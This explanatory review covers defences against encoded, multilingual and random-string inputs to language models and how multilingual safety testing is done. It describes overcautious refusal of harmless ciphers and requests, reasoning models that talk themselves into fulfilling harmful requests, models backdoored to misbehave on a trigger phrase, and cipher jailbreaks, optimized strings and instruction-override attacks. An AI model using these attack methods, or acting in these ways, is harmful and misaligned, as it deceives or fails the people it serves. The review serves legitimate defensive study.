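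They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. To measure how unfamiliar a trivia question was, they sampled 12 answers from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones. They then trained one copy to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. They trained another copy on the same number of "I don't know" replies, but assigned them to questions at random. How often this copy gave that reply didn't depend on how familiar the question was.

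Another experiment compared two reward schemes for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and gets a numerical reward for each.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | What the model did as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | −3 | Guessed at random more often |
| +2 | −3 | 0 | Abstained more often |

On a question with four options, a random guess scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. That is better than −3 but worse than 0, so each model learned the behavior with the higher expected reward. Under the second scheme, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 3(1 − p), where p is the model's confidence, so answering is worthwhile only when p is above 0.6. A developer can raise this threshold by increasing the penalty for wrong answers.

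The obvious way to apply this to random strings is to include some in the alignment data, with a reply such as "I can't find a message in this." Gupta and colleagues did much the same for text classifiers with their "invalid" label. But Kang and colleagues' questions were in ordinary English, about obscure subjects. They distinguish these from inputs that don't resemble the fine-tuning data at all, for which they say models tend to produce nonsense. A model that has learned to admit ignorance about minor films may therefore not do so when given a corrupted file.

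The same problem affects the reward models that score replies during training. A reward model that can't check a claim may give it a high score, which teaches the language model to invent things. Kang and colleagues trained a more conservative reward model on answers from the same pretrained model it was built on. Most of the examples unfamiliar to the reward model were therefore wrong and had low scores. Language models trained with it wrote biographies in which 64% of the stated facts were true, compared with 53% with a standard reward model. For plot summaries, the figures were 80% and 54%. By analogy, a reward model that can't read a cipher should give a low score to a confident decoding.

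A model may use a cautious default too often. If it has learned to give up on anything strange, it may tell the parent who writes in Twi that it doesn't understand, even when it understands most of the question. Kang and colleagues also say that partly familiar questions need more study.

### Adding more kinds of input

A more direct approach is to put ciphers and more languages into the alignment data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) provides controlled evidence for adding languages. It used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make a preferred reply more likely relative to a worse one. Training only in English wasn't enough to make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Training in several languages could improve safety without lowering scores on a multilingual test of general knowledge.

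It is less clear how much this helps with languages missing from the data. Aziz and colleagues adjusted their classifier, which detects harmful requests from a model's activations, using examples from one low-resource language and then tested it on others. The scores below combine the share of harmful requests the classifier caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect.

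| Model | Same language | Other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.628 |

For Gemma, training examples in one language worked almost as well for the others, but for Llama much of the benefit was lost. Training may transfer less well between ciphers than between languages. After training on one set of language games, Llama-3.1-70B still failed to recognize harmful content in others. Developers also can't include every cipher in training, since there are about 4 × 10^26 ways to rearrange the English alphabet.

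Extra data can even do harm. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models to imitate the multilingual refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, and the models became less safe. The content of the examples also matters. In a small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* built on a method that uses about 1,000 safety examples with written reasoning, and found that translating the reasoning as well as the prompts made an important difference.

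The data should also include harmless requests in each format. If every Base64 example is a harmful request paired with a refusal, a model can fit the data perfectly by refusing all Base64. A few hundred encoded questions about recipes and capital cities, with normal answers, would rule that out.

### Reasoning about the request first

A model that decodes a message before deciding how to respond can use the safety training it already has. In Bin Safi's tests, small models usually refused harmful requests more often when they had to write out the decoded text first. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to do something similar in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before replying.

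OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to train a model to recall a safety policy that isn't in its prompt. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant safety policy in the prompt, collects the model's reasoning and replies, and filters out poor ones. Next it removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning with a reward model that is given the policies.

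In OpenAI's main example, a user asks in ROT13 for help avoiding the police. The o1 model decodes the request, compares it with the policy and refuses. In its reasoning, o1 also treats the cipher as a sign that the user is trying to get around the policy. That is reasonable here, but the same suspicion could lead it to refuse a harmless puzzle. OpenAI reports that the method generalizes strongly to out-of-distribution safety scenarios, and that o1 is better than GPT-4o at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A single transcript can't show how often o1 handles ciphers correctly, or whether its safety training already contained some.

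Research outside OpenAI suggests why reasoning could help. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) sampled several replies to each request from models with ordinary refusal training. The best reply was much safer when they sampled more replies, so the models could often produce a safe reply but didn't do so reliably. The researchers attribute this to superficial shortcuts learned in refusal training. They report that models trained to reason from written guidelines instead were much better at handling attacks unlike their training data.

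Small models don't get the full benefit of training on safety reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the reasoning of other, mostly larger models. The trained models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe replies, and in those replies their activations stayed closer to what they had been before training. Often they failed once but gave safe replies in most of eight attempts at the same request. If 60% of a model's replies to a request are safe, the chance that all eight are unsafe is 0.4^8, or about 0.07%, so the main difficulty is picking a safe one.

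Pathmanathan and Huang picked the reply whose activations least resembled the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, none of which was built around encoded text. It also lowered scores by about 8% on math and 11% on general knowledge, and the model has to write eight replies for each one the user sees. A poor choice of teacher did more harm. The largest model lost about half of its general ability when it learned from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

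Reasoning can also weaken safety. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that after training on ordinary math or code problems, reasoning models justified fulfilling harmful requests, for instance by assuming that the user had a good purpose. A model that has only partly decoded a message might make such assumptions even more easily.

A separate model can do the reasoning instead. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) trained a small safety classifier to write out its reasons before judging a conversation. It did better than a version that gave only a verdict in every language tested, even before any training to align the languages with one another. The written reasons could help people check the classifier's decisions, though the researchers found the quality of the reasons hard to evaluate.

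Any of these methods needs a limit on how long a model may think. On random strings, GPT-5.4 sometimes used all of its 20,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and produced no visible reply.

### Converting input to plain language

Developers can also have a separate program decode or translate a message before the assistant sees it. The assistant then answers a plain version, for which it has plenty of alignment data. This would implement the same-meaning rule almost directly if the conversion were always right.

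Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, consider it impractical to recover the plain request from an arbitrary disguised one. But they simulated doing this perfectly on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They recorded the model's activations on the plain question and copied them over its activations on the version with the suggestion. The model avoided following the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the model could still draw on the suggestion while writing its reply.

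A real converter would make mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, could read letter-shift ciphers but could rarely read Bacon's cipher. Languages usually require two conversions, one for the question and one for the answer. If each keeps a crucial detail 95% of the time, the detail survives both only about 90% of the time. Details without a common English name, such as a local medicine, are probably the most likely to get lost, and the question may be about them.

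The converter must also select what to convert. A log full of identifiers could yield many accidental decodings, so the converter should try only formats the sender might plausibly have used.

Decoding can also hide where text came from. If an agent finds Base64 on a web page and the converter passes on the decoded text without its source, the agent may mistake that text for an instruction from the user. The converter should label the decoded text with its source and keep the original. The agent can then treat text from the web page as data and a message the user wrote in cipher as a request.

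### Blocking improbable text

A perplexity filter blocks a message if a language model predicts its text too poorly. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests written in plain English. The filter caught every optimized string from a standard search method. By design, it let through all the harmful requests in that collection, because it tests how predictable text is, not whether it is harmful. It also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions.

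A 10% false positive rate would be hard to accept in practice. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains an optimized string. A filter that catches all of these messages and flags 10% of the rest will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each optimized string it catches.

Averaging can also hide a short, strange string in a long document. If 1,980 ordinary tokens have an average negative log-probability of 3 and 20 strange ones have an average of 12, the average for the whole text is 3.09. Its perplexity is about 22, compared with 20 without the strange tokens. The researchers therefore also checked the text in ten-token windows. A window that contains only the strange tokens has a perplexity of about 160,000. But a window filled by a web address or a serial number can also have a high perplexity.

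*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes efforts to defend Google's assistant against instructions hidden in material such as emails. In its tests, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against readable attacks. The paper lists code, web addresses and math as likely sources of false alarms, so an agent that works with code all day would presumably trigger the filter often.

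Rare languages could cause false alarms as well, though the evidence is indirect. Some programs for detecting machine-written text also rely on the probability a language model assigns to it. In tests on 18 languages, *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) found that two well-known detectors largely failed on scripts such as Arabic, Chinese and Greek, and on languages with many accented letters, such as Czech and Polish. The researchers attribute this to tokenizers that break such text into small pieces, which makes the probability estimates less stable.

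The errors could go in either direction. Suppose a model gives an Amharic letter a negative log-probability of 6. If the letter is one token, its perplexity is about 400. If a tokenizer splits the letter into three byte tokens with the same total, the perplexity is about 7. A threshold chosen for English therefore has no fixed meaning in Amharic.

*Luminol-AIDetect* did better by comparing a text's perplexity with that of a shuffled copy. A similar comparison might help separate rare languages from random strings, because shuffling a sentence should make it more surprising to any model that knows some of the language, while shuffling a random string leaves it just as random. But a model that knows almost no Twi might show no difference between a Twi sentence and its shuffled copy.

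When a filter flags an input, it could prompt the assistant to ask what the user meant, or mark the text as data, instead of refusing. False alarms would then do much less harm, although an agent running unattended would have nobody to ask.

### Training for the same response

In consistency training, a model learns to respond to an altered prompt as it already responds to the original. Irpan and colleagues compared two versions. In the output-based version, they collected the model's replies to plain prompts and trained it to give the same replies when the prompts came with misleading or manipulative text. In the activation-based version, they trained the model to reduce this quantity:

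average of ‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here h is the activation of the model being trained, h₀ is the original model's activation, and the average is over every layer and the final tokens that both prompts share.

They tried both on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's fast commercial model at the time, with its reasoning turned off. The table gives averages over two sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

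| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Output-based training lowered the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The choice of training data probably contributed. The researchers kept only examples in which the model refused the plain request and answered the altered one, so the model learned to copy only refusals. They expect adding harmless examples to fix this. The size of the increase in refusals is uncertain because the test included only 191 harmless requests.

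The alterations they describe include role-play, added text and long lists of harmless requests, all much closer to natural text than a cipher is. Output-based training would be easy to adapt. A developer would train the model to answer a question about bread written in Base64 with the answer it gives to the plain-text version. The activation-based version is less suitable because it compares only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. A question and its Base64 version may share only the marker that ends the prompt.

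Consistency training could also teach a model to treat a random string as data. The model would be given an ordinary conversation with a random string added, and trained to produce the reply it gives without the string. Irpan and colleagues did something similar when they put adversarial text before and after requests.

Training on one example of a problem can help with others of the same kind. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied prompts whose biographical facts lead a model to take on the identity of the person described. They trained Gemma-3-27B on 200 such prompts about one person, mixed with 200 ordinary instructions, and tested it on 43 others. After output-based training, the model no longer took on any of the identities, and it still behaved well with harmless ones.

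They also tested models that had learned to misbehave when a certain phrase appeared in the system prompt. Output-based training nearly eliminated the misbehavior, and it also helped when the phrase was paraphrased. Activation-based methods were less reliable. In one test of how Gemma reacts when a user keeps rejecting its answers, these methods made it express distress more often. All of these tests used readable prompts, so they don't show whether training on one cipher would help with another.

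*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* proposes extending ordinary safety training to make a model's internal representations of the same text in several languages point in the same direction, with the aim of avoiding the need to collect large sets of good answers in every language.

Aziz and colleagues' intervention also works on activations but doesn't change the model's weights. It adds or removes the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, depending on the classifier's output. Replies took only 0.7% to 2.2% longer. Without any examples from the low-resource languages, the intervention raised the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 15 to 39 percentage points for Qwen and from 60 to 76 for Gemma, but lowered it from 27 to 19 for Llama. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, Llama's gap rose to 42.

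The causes of the remaining failures differed between the models. The classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that Gemma still didn't refuse. It had caught 68% of those that Qwen didn't refuse, but Qwen answered them anyway or gave some other reply that wasn't a refusal. A better classifier would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which users of commercial models don't have.

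Consistency training can only make a model behave as well as it already does in plain language. Irpan and colleagues warn that it can make a model consistently unsafe if the original replies are bad. The original reply may also need changes before the model is trained to copy it. For example, a parent in Ghana who asks about a fever shouldn't get the phone number of an American clinic.

### Limiting output on every input

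Training and filters can fail on a string that nobody has tried. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on off-topic replies from chatbots with a narrow subject, such as health. The limit holds for every input, including optimized strings.

The method uses a second, much smaller model, called the guide, which has learned only from text on the permitted subject. The main model reads the user's message x and proposes a reply y. The guide never sees the message, so no string in it can influence the guide directly. It only estimates how probable the reply is as a piece of text on the subject. The system accepts the reply if

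log₂( L(y | x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN

where L(y | x) is the main model's probability for the reply, G(y) is the guide's, N is the number of tokens in the reply, and k sets how strict the test is. If the reply fails, the main model tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system abstains. For the whole system M, this guarantees that

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y), for every input x

To see why, suppose an attacker finds a string x that makes the main model almost certain to write some off-topic reply y. L(y | x) is then close to 1 while G(y) is tiny, so the reply fails the test. The reply passes only if the attacker uses a string for which L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). With such a string, the main model writes the reply with at most that probability on each attempt, so the chance of getting it in T attempts is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

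For a 20-token reply with k = 2 and T = 1, the system accepts the reply if the main model's probability per token is, on average, at most 2² = 4 times the guide's. If the main model gives each token a probability of 0.1, and the guide gives each token 0.05 in an on-topic reply and 0.01 in an off-topic one, the ratios are 2 and 10, so the system accepts the on-topic reply and rejects the off-topic one. The upper limit on the probability of producing the off-topic reply is 2^40 × 0.01^20, or about 10^−28, whatever the user types. With T = 5, the limit would be five times as high.

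That limit applies to only one exact sequence of tokens, so it is less reassuring than it looks. There are many ways to word an off-topic reply. If 10^30 of them had the same limit, the limits would add up to about 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the limits over all forbidden replies, and instead report the worst limit among a finite set of test replies.

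The researchers imagine a service that handles ten requests per second, or about 315 million a year, and can tolerate one off-topic reply from the test set in that time. They suggest that the guarantee limit each reply's probability to about 10^−9. That is low enough for any single reply, but if the set has 1,000 replies and an attacker could bring all of them to the limit, the total could reach 10^−6 per request, or 315 off-topic replies a year. To be safe, the service would need a limit 1,000 times lower.

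Lower limits make the system reject more good replies. Emde and colleagues built a medical system from Llama-3-8B and a 184-million-parameter guide. It rejected about 15% of on-topic replies when the limit was 10^−5 on every off-topic test reply. They also scored it on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, and counted an answer only if the system would accept the correct full-length reply.

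| Limit on each off-topic test reply | Score on PubMedQA |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10^−5 | 66.7% |
| 10^−10 | 47.7% |

The system also makes other errors because the guide doesn't take the question into account. In the researchers' example, "Once a year" is a good answer from a tax chatbot about filing a return, but the system might also accept it as an answer about how often to shower. The guide also may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical system could still give dangerously wrong advice. And if the guide was trained only on English, it will probably assign a very low probability to a correct reply in Twi, and the system will reject it.

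### Which method suits which rule?

| Method | Rules it can implement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a default | Ask when unsure, or refuse | Text the model could partly read |
| Adding more kinds of input | Any, for the kinds included | New ciphers and languages |
| Reasoning first | Any that developers can write down | Strings that affect the model before it starts to reason |
| Converting the input | Same meaning | Text with no message, or several possible ones |
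| Perplexity filter | Refuse, ask, or treat as data | Readable attacks, and harmless code and data |
| Consistency training | Same meaning, or treat as data | Cases where the plain reply is wrong |
| Domain certification | Forbid the worst, if that means going off topic | Harmful replies on the permitted subject |

For a general assistant, the most promising combination seems to be reasoning and consistency training, with harmless encoded requests in the training data and a model that asks by default when it can't find a message. Domain certification would make little sense because almost every subject is permitted.

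Agents need safeguards on their actions as well as their text, and ordinary software can provide some of them. If a program requires the user to press a button before it deletes files, no string the model reads can remove that step. Such checks enforce a ban on the worst actions more simply than any training could, as long as developers can list those actions in advance and users read requests before approving them.

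The order of the methods matters too. A strict perplexity filter in front of a reasoning model would block some Base64 questions that the model could have decoded and answered. Putting the filter's warning in the model's prompt instead of blocking the input would avoid this, but the model would then also receive any optimized string the filter caught.

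## How can behavior be tested on inputs too many to sample?

No test can cover every string a model accepts. Sampling gives a failure rate for the kind of input the testers chose, and an automated search can find failures that sampling would miss. Neither can show that a model never fails. The results also depend on the translations and the graders, which are both less reliable in rare languages.

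### What a sample can show

A 100,000-token vocabulary allows 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, which is about the length of a sentence. If a billion computers had each tested a billion of these strings per second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about 4 × 10^35 of them, or fewer than one in 10^64. Current models accept much longer inputs.

A fairly small sample can put an upper limit on a model's failure rate, however many possible inputs there are. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance less than 5%. After 3,000 trials without a failure, they can rule out failure rates above about 0.1%, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

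The trials have to be independent, though. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 questions, each written in 30 ciphers. If a model that handles a question well in one cipher usually does so in the others, the test may be little more informative than 100 independent trials, which would give a limit of about 3%.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the testers sampled. Suppose they drew all 20 tokens uniformly at random. Even if there were 10^40 sensible English strings of that length, the chance of drawing one would be 10^−60. The sample would almost certainly contain no Base64 questions, Twi sentences or optimized strings either, so a perfect score would be no evidence of how the model handles any of these inputs.

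There is no obvious distribution of strange inputs to sample from. Even "random" could mean random tokens, characters or bytes. The choice can matter a lot, since Nemotron gave extremely long replies far more often to one set of random-looking prompts than to another.

The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of Base64 questions, 5% of Amharic questions and 30% of random strings. If these make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the test, the overall failure rate is 0.84%. With equal shares it is 11.7%. Weighting inputs by their share of real traffic would show how often users encounter failures, but a language with few users would have little effect on the result. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends reporting results by language and type of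 harm instead of combining them into one score.

### Comparing pairs of inputs

Testers often don't know the right reply to a strange input. Software testers who similarly can't work out a program's correct output can use metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs relate to each other as they should. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a program gives the same value for 1.2 and π − 1.2, because if the values differ, at least one is wrong.

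Testers can compare a language model's replies to two inputs that have the same meaning. Broomfield and colleagues aim for equally safe responses to both inputs, and call a system "M-link safe" if it meets this goal for a particular way, M, of pairing inputs.

A harmless pair might be "How long do I boil an egg?" and "Ipx mpoh ep J cpjm bo fhh?", the same question with each letter moved one place forward in the alphabet. If the model gives a sensible time for both, it has followed the same-meaning rule. If it answers the plain question but refuses the other, it has broken that rule, but a developer who wants it to refuse unreadable input would be satisfied. If it replies that the text is a cipher asking about boiled eggs, it has treated the message as data. The test can detect these differences, but deciding which ones are faults requires a specification.

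This pair can't show whether the model asks for clarification at the right times, since the right times depend on how confident the model is in its interpretation. It also can't check a ban on the worst responses, because a model that gave the same dangerous advice for both inputs would pass. Random strings have no plain version, so testers can instead compare an ordinary conversation with the same conversation plus a random string. If the string changes the substance of the reply, the model hasn't treated it as data.

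Some differences are just chance. A model that refuses a borderline question half the time will treat two identical copies of it differently half the time. Testers should therefore also compare the plain question with itself to measure how often the responses differ by chance, and look for differences above that rate. The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. In their main tests with images, Broomfield and colleagues ran each request three times and counted an attack as successful if any run produced a harmful reply. Under that rule, an attack that works 10% of the time would count as successful about 27% of the time, assuming the runs are independent.

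Good pairs are harder to write for languages than for ciphers. Faruna wrote the West African requests directly in each language so that they would sound natural, but their framing didn't match the English versions. Translating the blunt English requests would have avoided that difference but might have produced sentences nobody would write. Testers could separate the effect of language from that of framing by writing a blunt and a framed version of each request in both languages.

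### Searching for the worst case

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI safety institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance for outside testers. It suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

If one string in 10^30 makes a model do something dangerous, random sampling will almost certainly never find it, but an automated search may approach it in small steps. For instance, optimized gibberish fooled reward models far more often than random gibberish did. A low failure rate on random strings is therefore little protection against someone searching for a failure.

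A search can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but if it finds none, there may still be failures that the method missed or needed more time or computing power to find. To judge how reassuring an unsuccessful search is, testers need to know how often the method finds failures that exist. They could estimate this by training copies of the model to misbehave on certain strings, then running the search on those copies.

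Suppose the testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has a flaw of this kind. If their search finds nothing in the real model, that chance falls to about 4% if the search found 90% of the flaws they planted, but only to about 26% if it found 20% of them. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, in which case the chance would fall less. No practical search would expose a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Ruling out failures on untried strings requires a mathematical guarantee such as domain certification, which suits only chatbots with a narrow subject.

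### The 2025 joint testing exercise

Members of the network tried out methods for multilingual safety testing in an exercise led by Singapore. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes their tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. A third model graded the replies, and then people graded them too.

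On average, people found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Both models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions, especially outside English. But they did worse on privacy in English than in several other languages.

These figures are only indicative, because each language had a single run and most had few reviewers. The reviewers' notes on what went wrong with the measurements are more useful for testing strange inputs.

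### Translations that change the request

Some translations changed what the model was being asked to do. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds much more innocent. A refusal in English and a helpful answer in Malay could therefore both be reasonable. In another Malay prompt, "Hello" became "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" isn't an English word.

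A correctly worded request can also stop testing what it was written to test. The reviewer of the Cantonese replies judged them by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems has expired. So a prompt meant to test whether a model would help someone illegally copy "The Waste Land" no longer described anything illegal.

Another difference arose because translators were told to leave ciphers unchanged. A French prompt could therefore contain an English sentence in ROT13, so the model had to handle two languages as well as the cipher.

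Translation errors probably don't explain most of the safety gap between languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyzed 1.9 million replies from 61 model configurations in ten languages and found only a weak correlation between mistranslation and the gap, with the effect probably concentrated in a few outliers. A bad translation can still ruin an individual pair, so testers should have a native speaker check any pair that gives a surprising result.

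### Judges that misread the reply

In the joint exercise, the automated judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese replies, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, a model gave a warning and then harmful information, and the judge accepted the reply because of the warning. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the beginning of the reply.

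Vij and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown for 400 Japanese replies from each model, which they don't identify by name.

| Japanese replies | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable replies the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable replies the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals, according to the judge | 67 | 150 |

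The judge agreed with human reviewers on whether a reply was acceptable for 95% of Model 2's replies, but it missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable ones. When failures are rare, a judge can score well on agreement by approving almost everything. Missed failures also raise the upper limit on the failure rate. If a judge catches only 11 of every 30 failures, 3,000 trials with none detected give a limit of about 0.27% instead of 0.1%. The true number of misses may be higher, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts and may have deferred to some of them.

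Other comparisons with people have given mixed results. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports more than 92% agreement with people on 1,280 samples in ten languages, for models that also process images. But that average could be high even if agreement was poor in one language or many failures were missed.

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports less encouraging results for Bashkir. It compared automated judges' scores with those of native speakers and found correlations of 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence, and only 0.16 for language correctness, which could have been chance. For language correctness, the judges ranked GPT-2 above a much newer Russian model, while native speakers did the opposite. A judge like this could easily mistake bad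 Bashkir for a competent answer.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that researchers tended to trust automated judges too much and usually relied on just one. Frontier Model Forum recommends checking a judge separately for each language. Testers could use pairs here as well, by giving the judge the same reply in two languages. In the joint exercise, the judge gave different verdicts on two similar stories about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition, one in English and one in Farsi.

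Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. Four reviewers of the Korean replies disagreed significantly in several cases, and some changed their minds when they looked again.

### Safe by accident

A model can pass a safety test because it didn't understand the question. In one French prompt, the developer told the model to avoid technical topics such as space travel, and the user asked it to decode a ROT13 sentence about the first crewed Moon landing. The model claimed that the sentence asked for the name of the world's largest country. This response counted as acceptable, although a model better at ROT13 might have failed.

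Similarly, many Telugu replies counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt. One model garbled a question about a student into a question about a "Bank High School", then refused to answer for privacy reasons. The Canadian team that reviewed the replies thought the best response to most of these prompts was to admit not understanding the language, but the models very rarely did.

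Testers can reduce this problem by recording misunderstandings separately from refusals and by measuring decoding on its own, as some cipher studies do. The joint exercise added a "not applicable" label for unclear cases, and Vij and colleagues recommend further labels for off-topic replies and gibberish.

A later exercise on AI agents had the opposite problem, because a low pass rate could mean that an agent was incompetent rather than dangerous. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two models in nine languages, using simulated tools. In some harmless tasks, an agent failed the safety test if it couldn't use its tools properly, and technical failures affected about 30% of harmless tasks in English.

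One automated judge in that exercise disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Each model had only 156 tasks per language. If an agent passed 40% of them, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 48%, which is too wide to reveal small differences between languages.

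The network's 2026 guidance recommends checking automated judges against people on a representative sample, but it doesn't cover adversarial tests of safeguards or tests of agents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network plans to give agents particular attention next. In a separate red-teaming challenge that Singapore ran in 2026, people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI apps leak data in English and regional languages. Singapore's AI safety institute says the challenge's report found inadequate multilingual protections across the apps.
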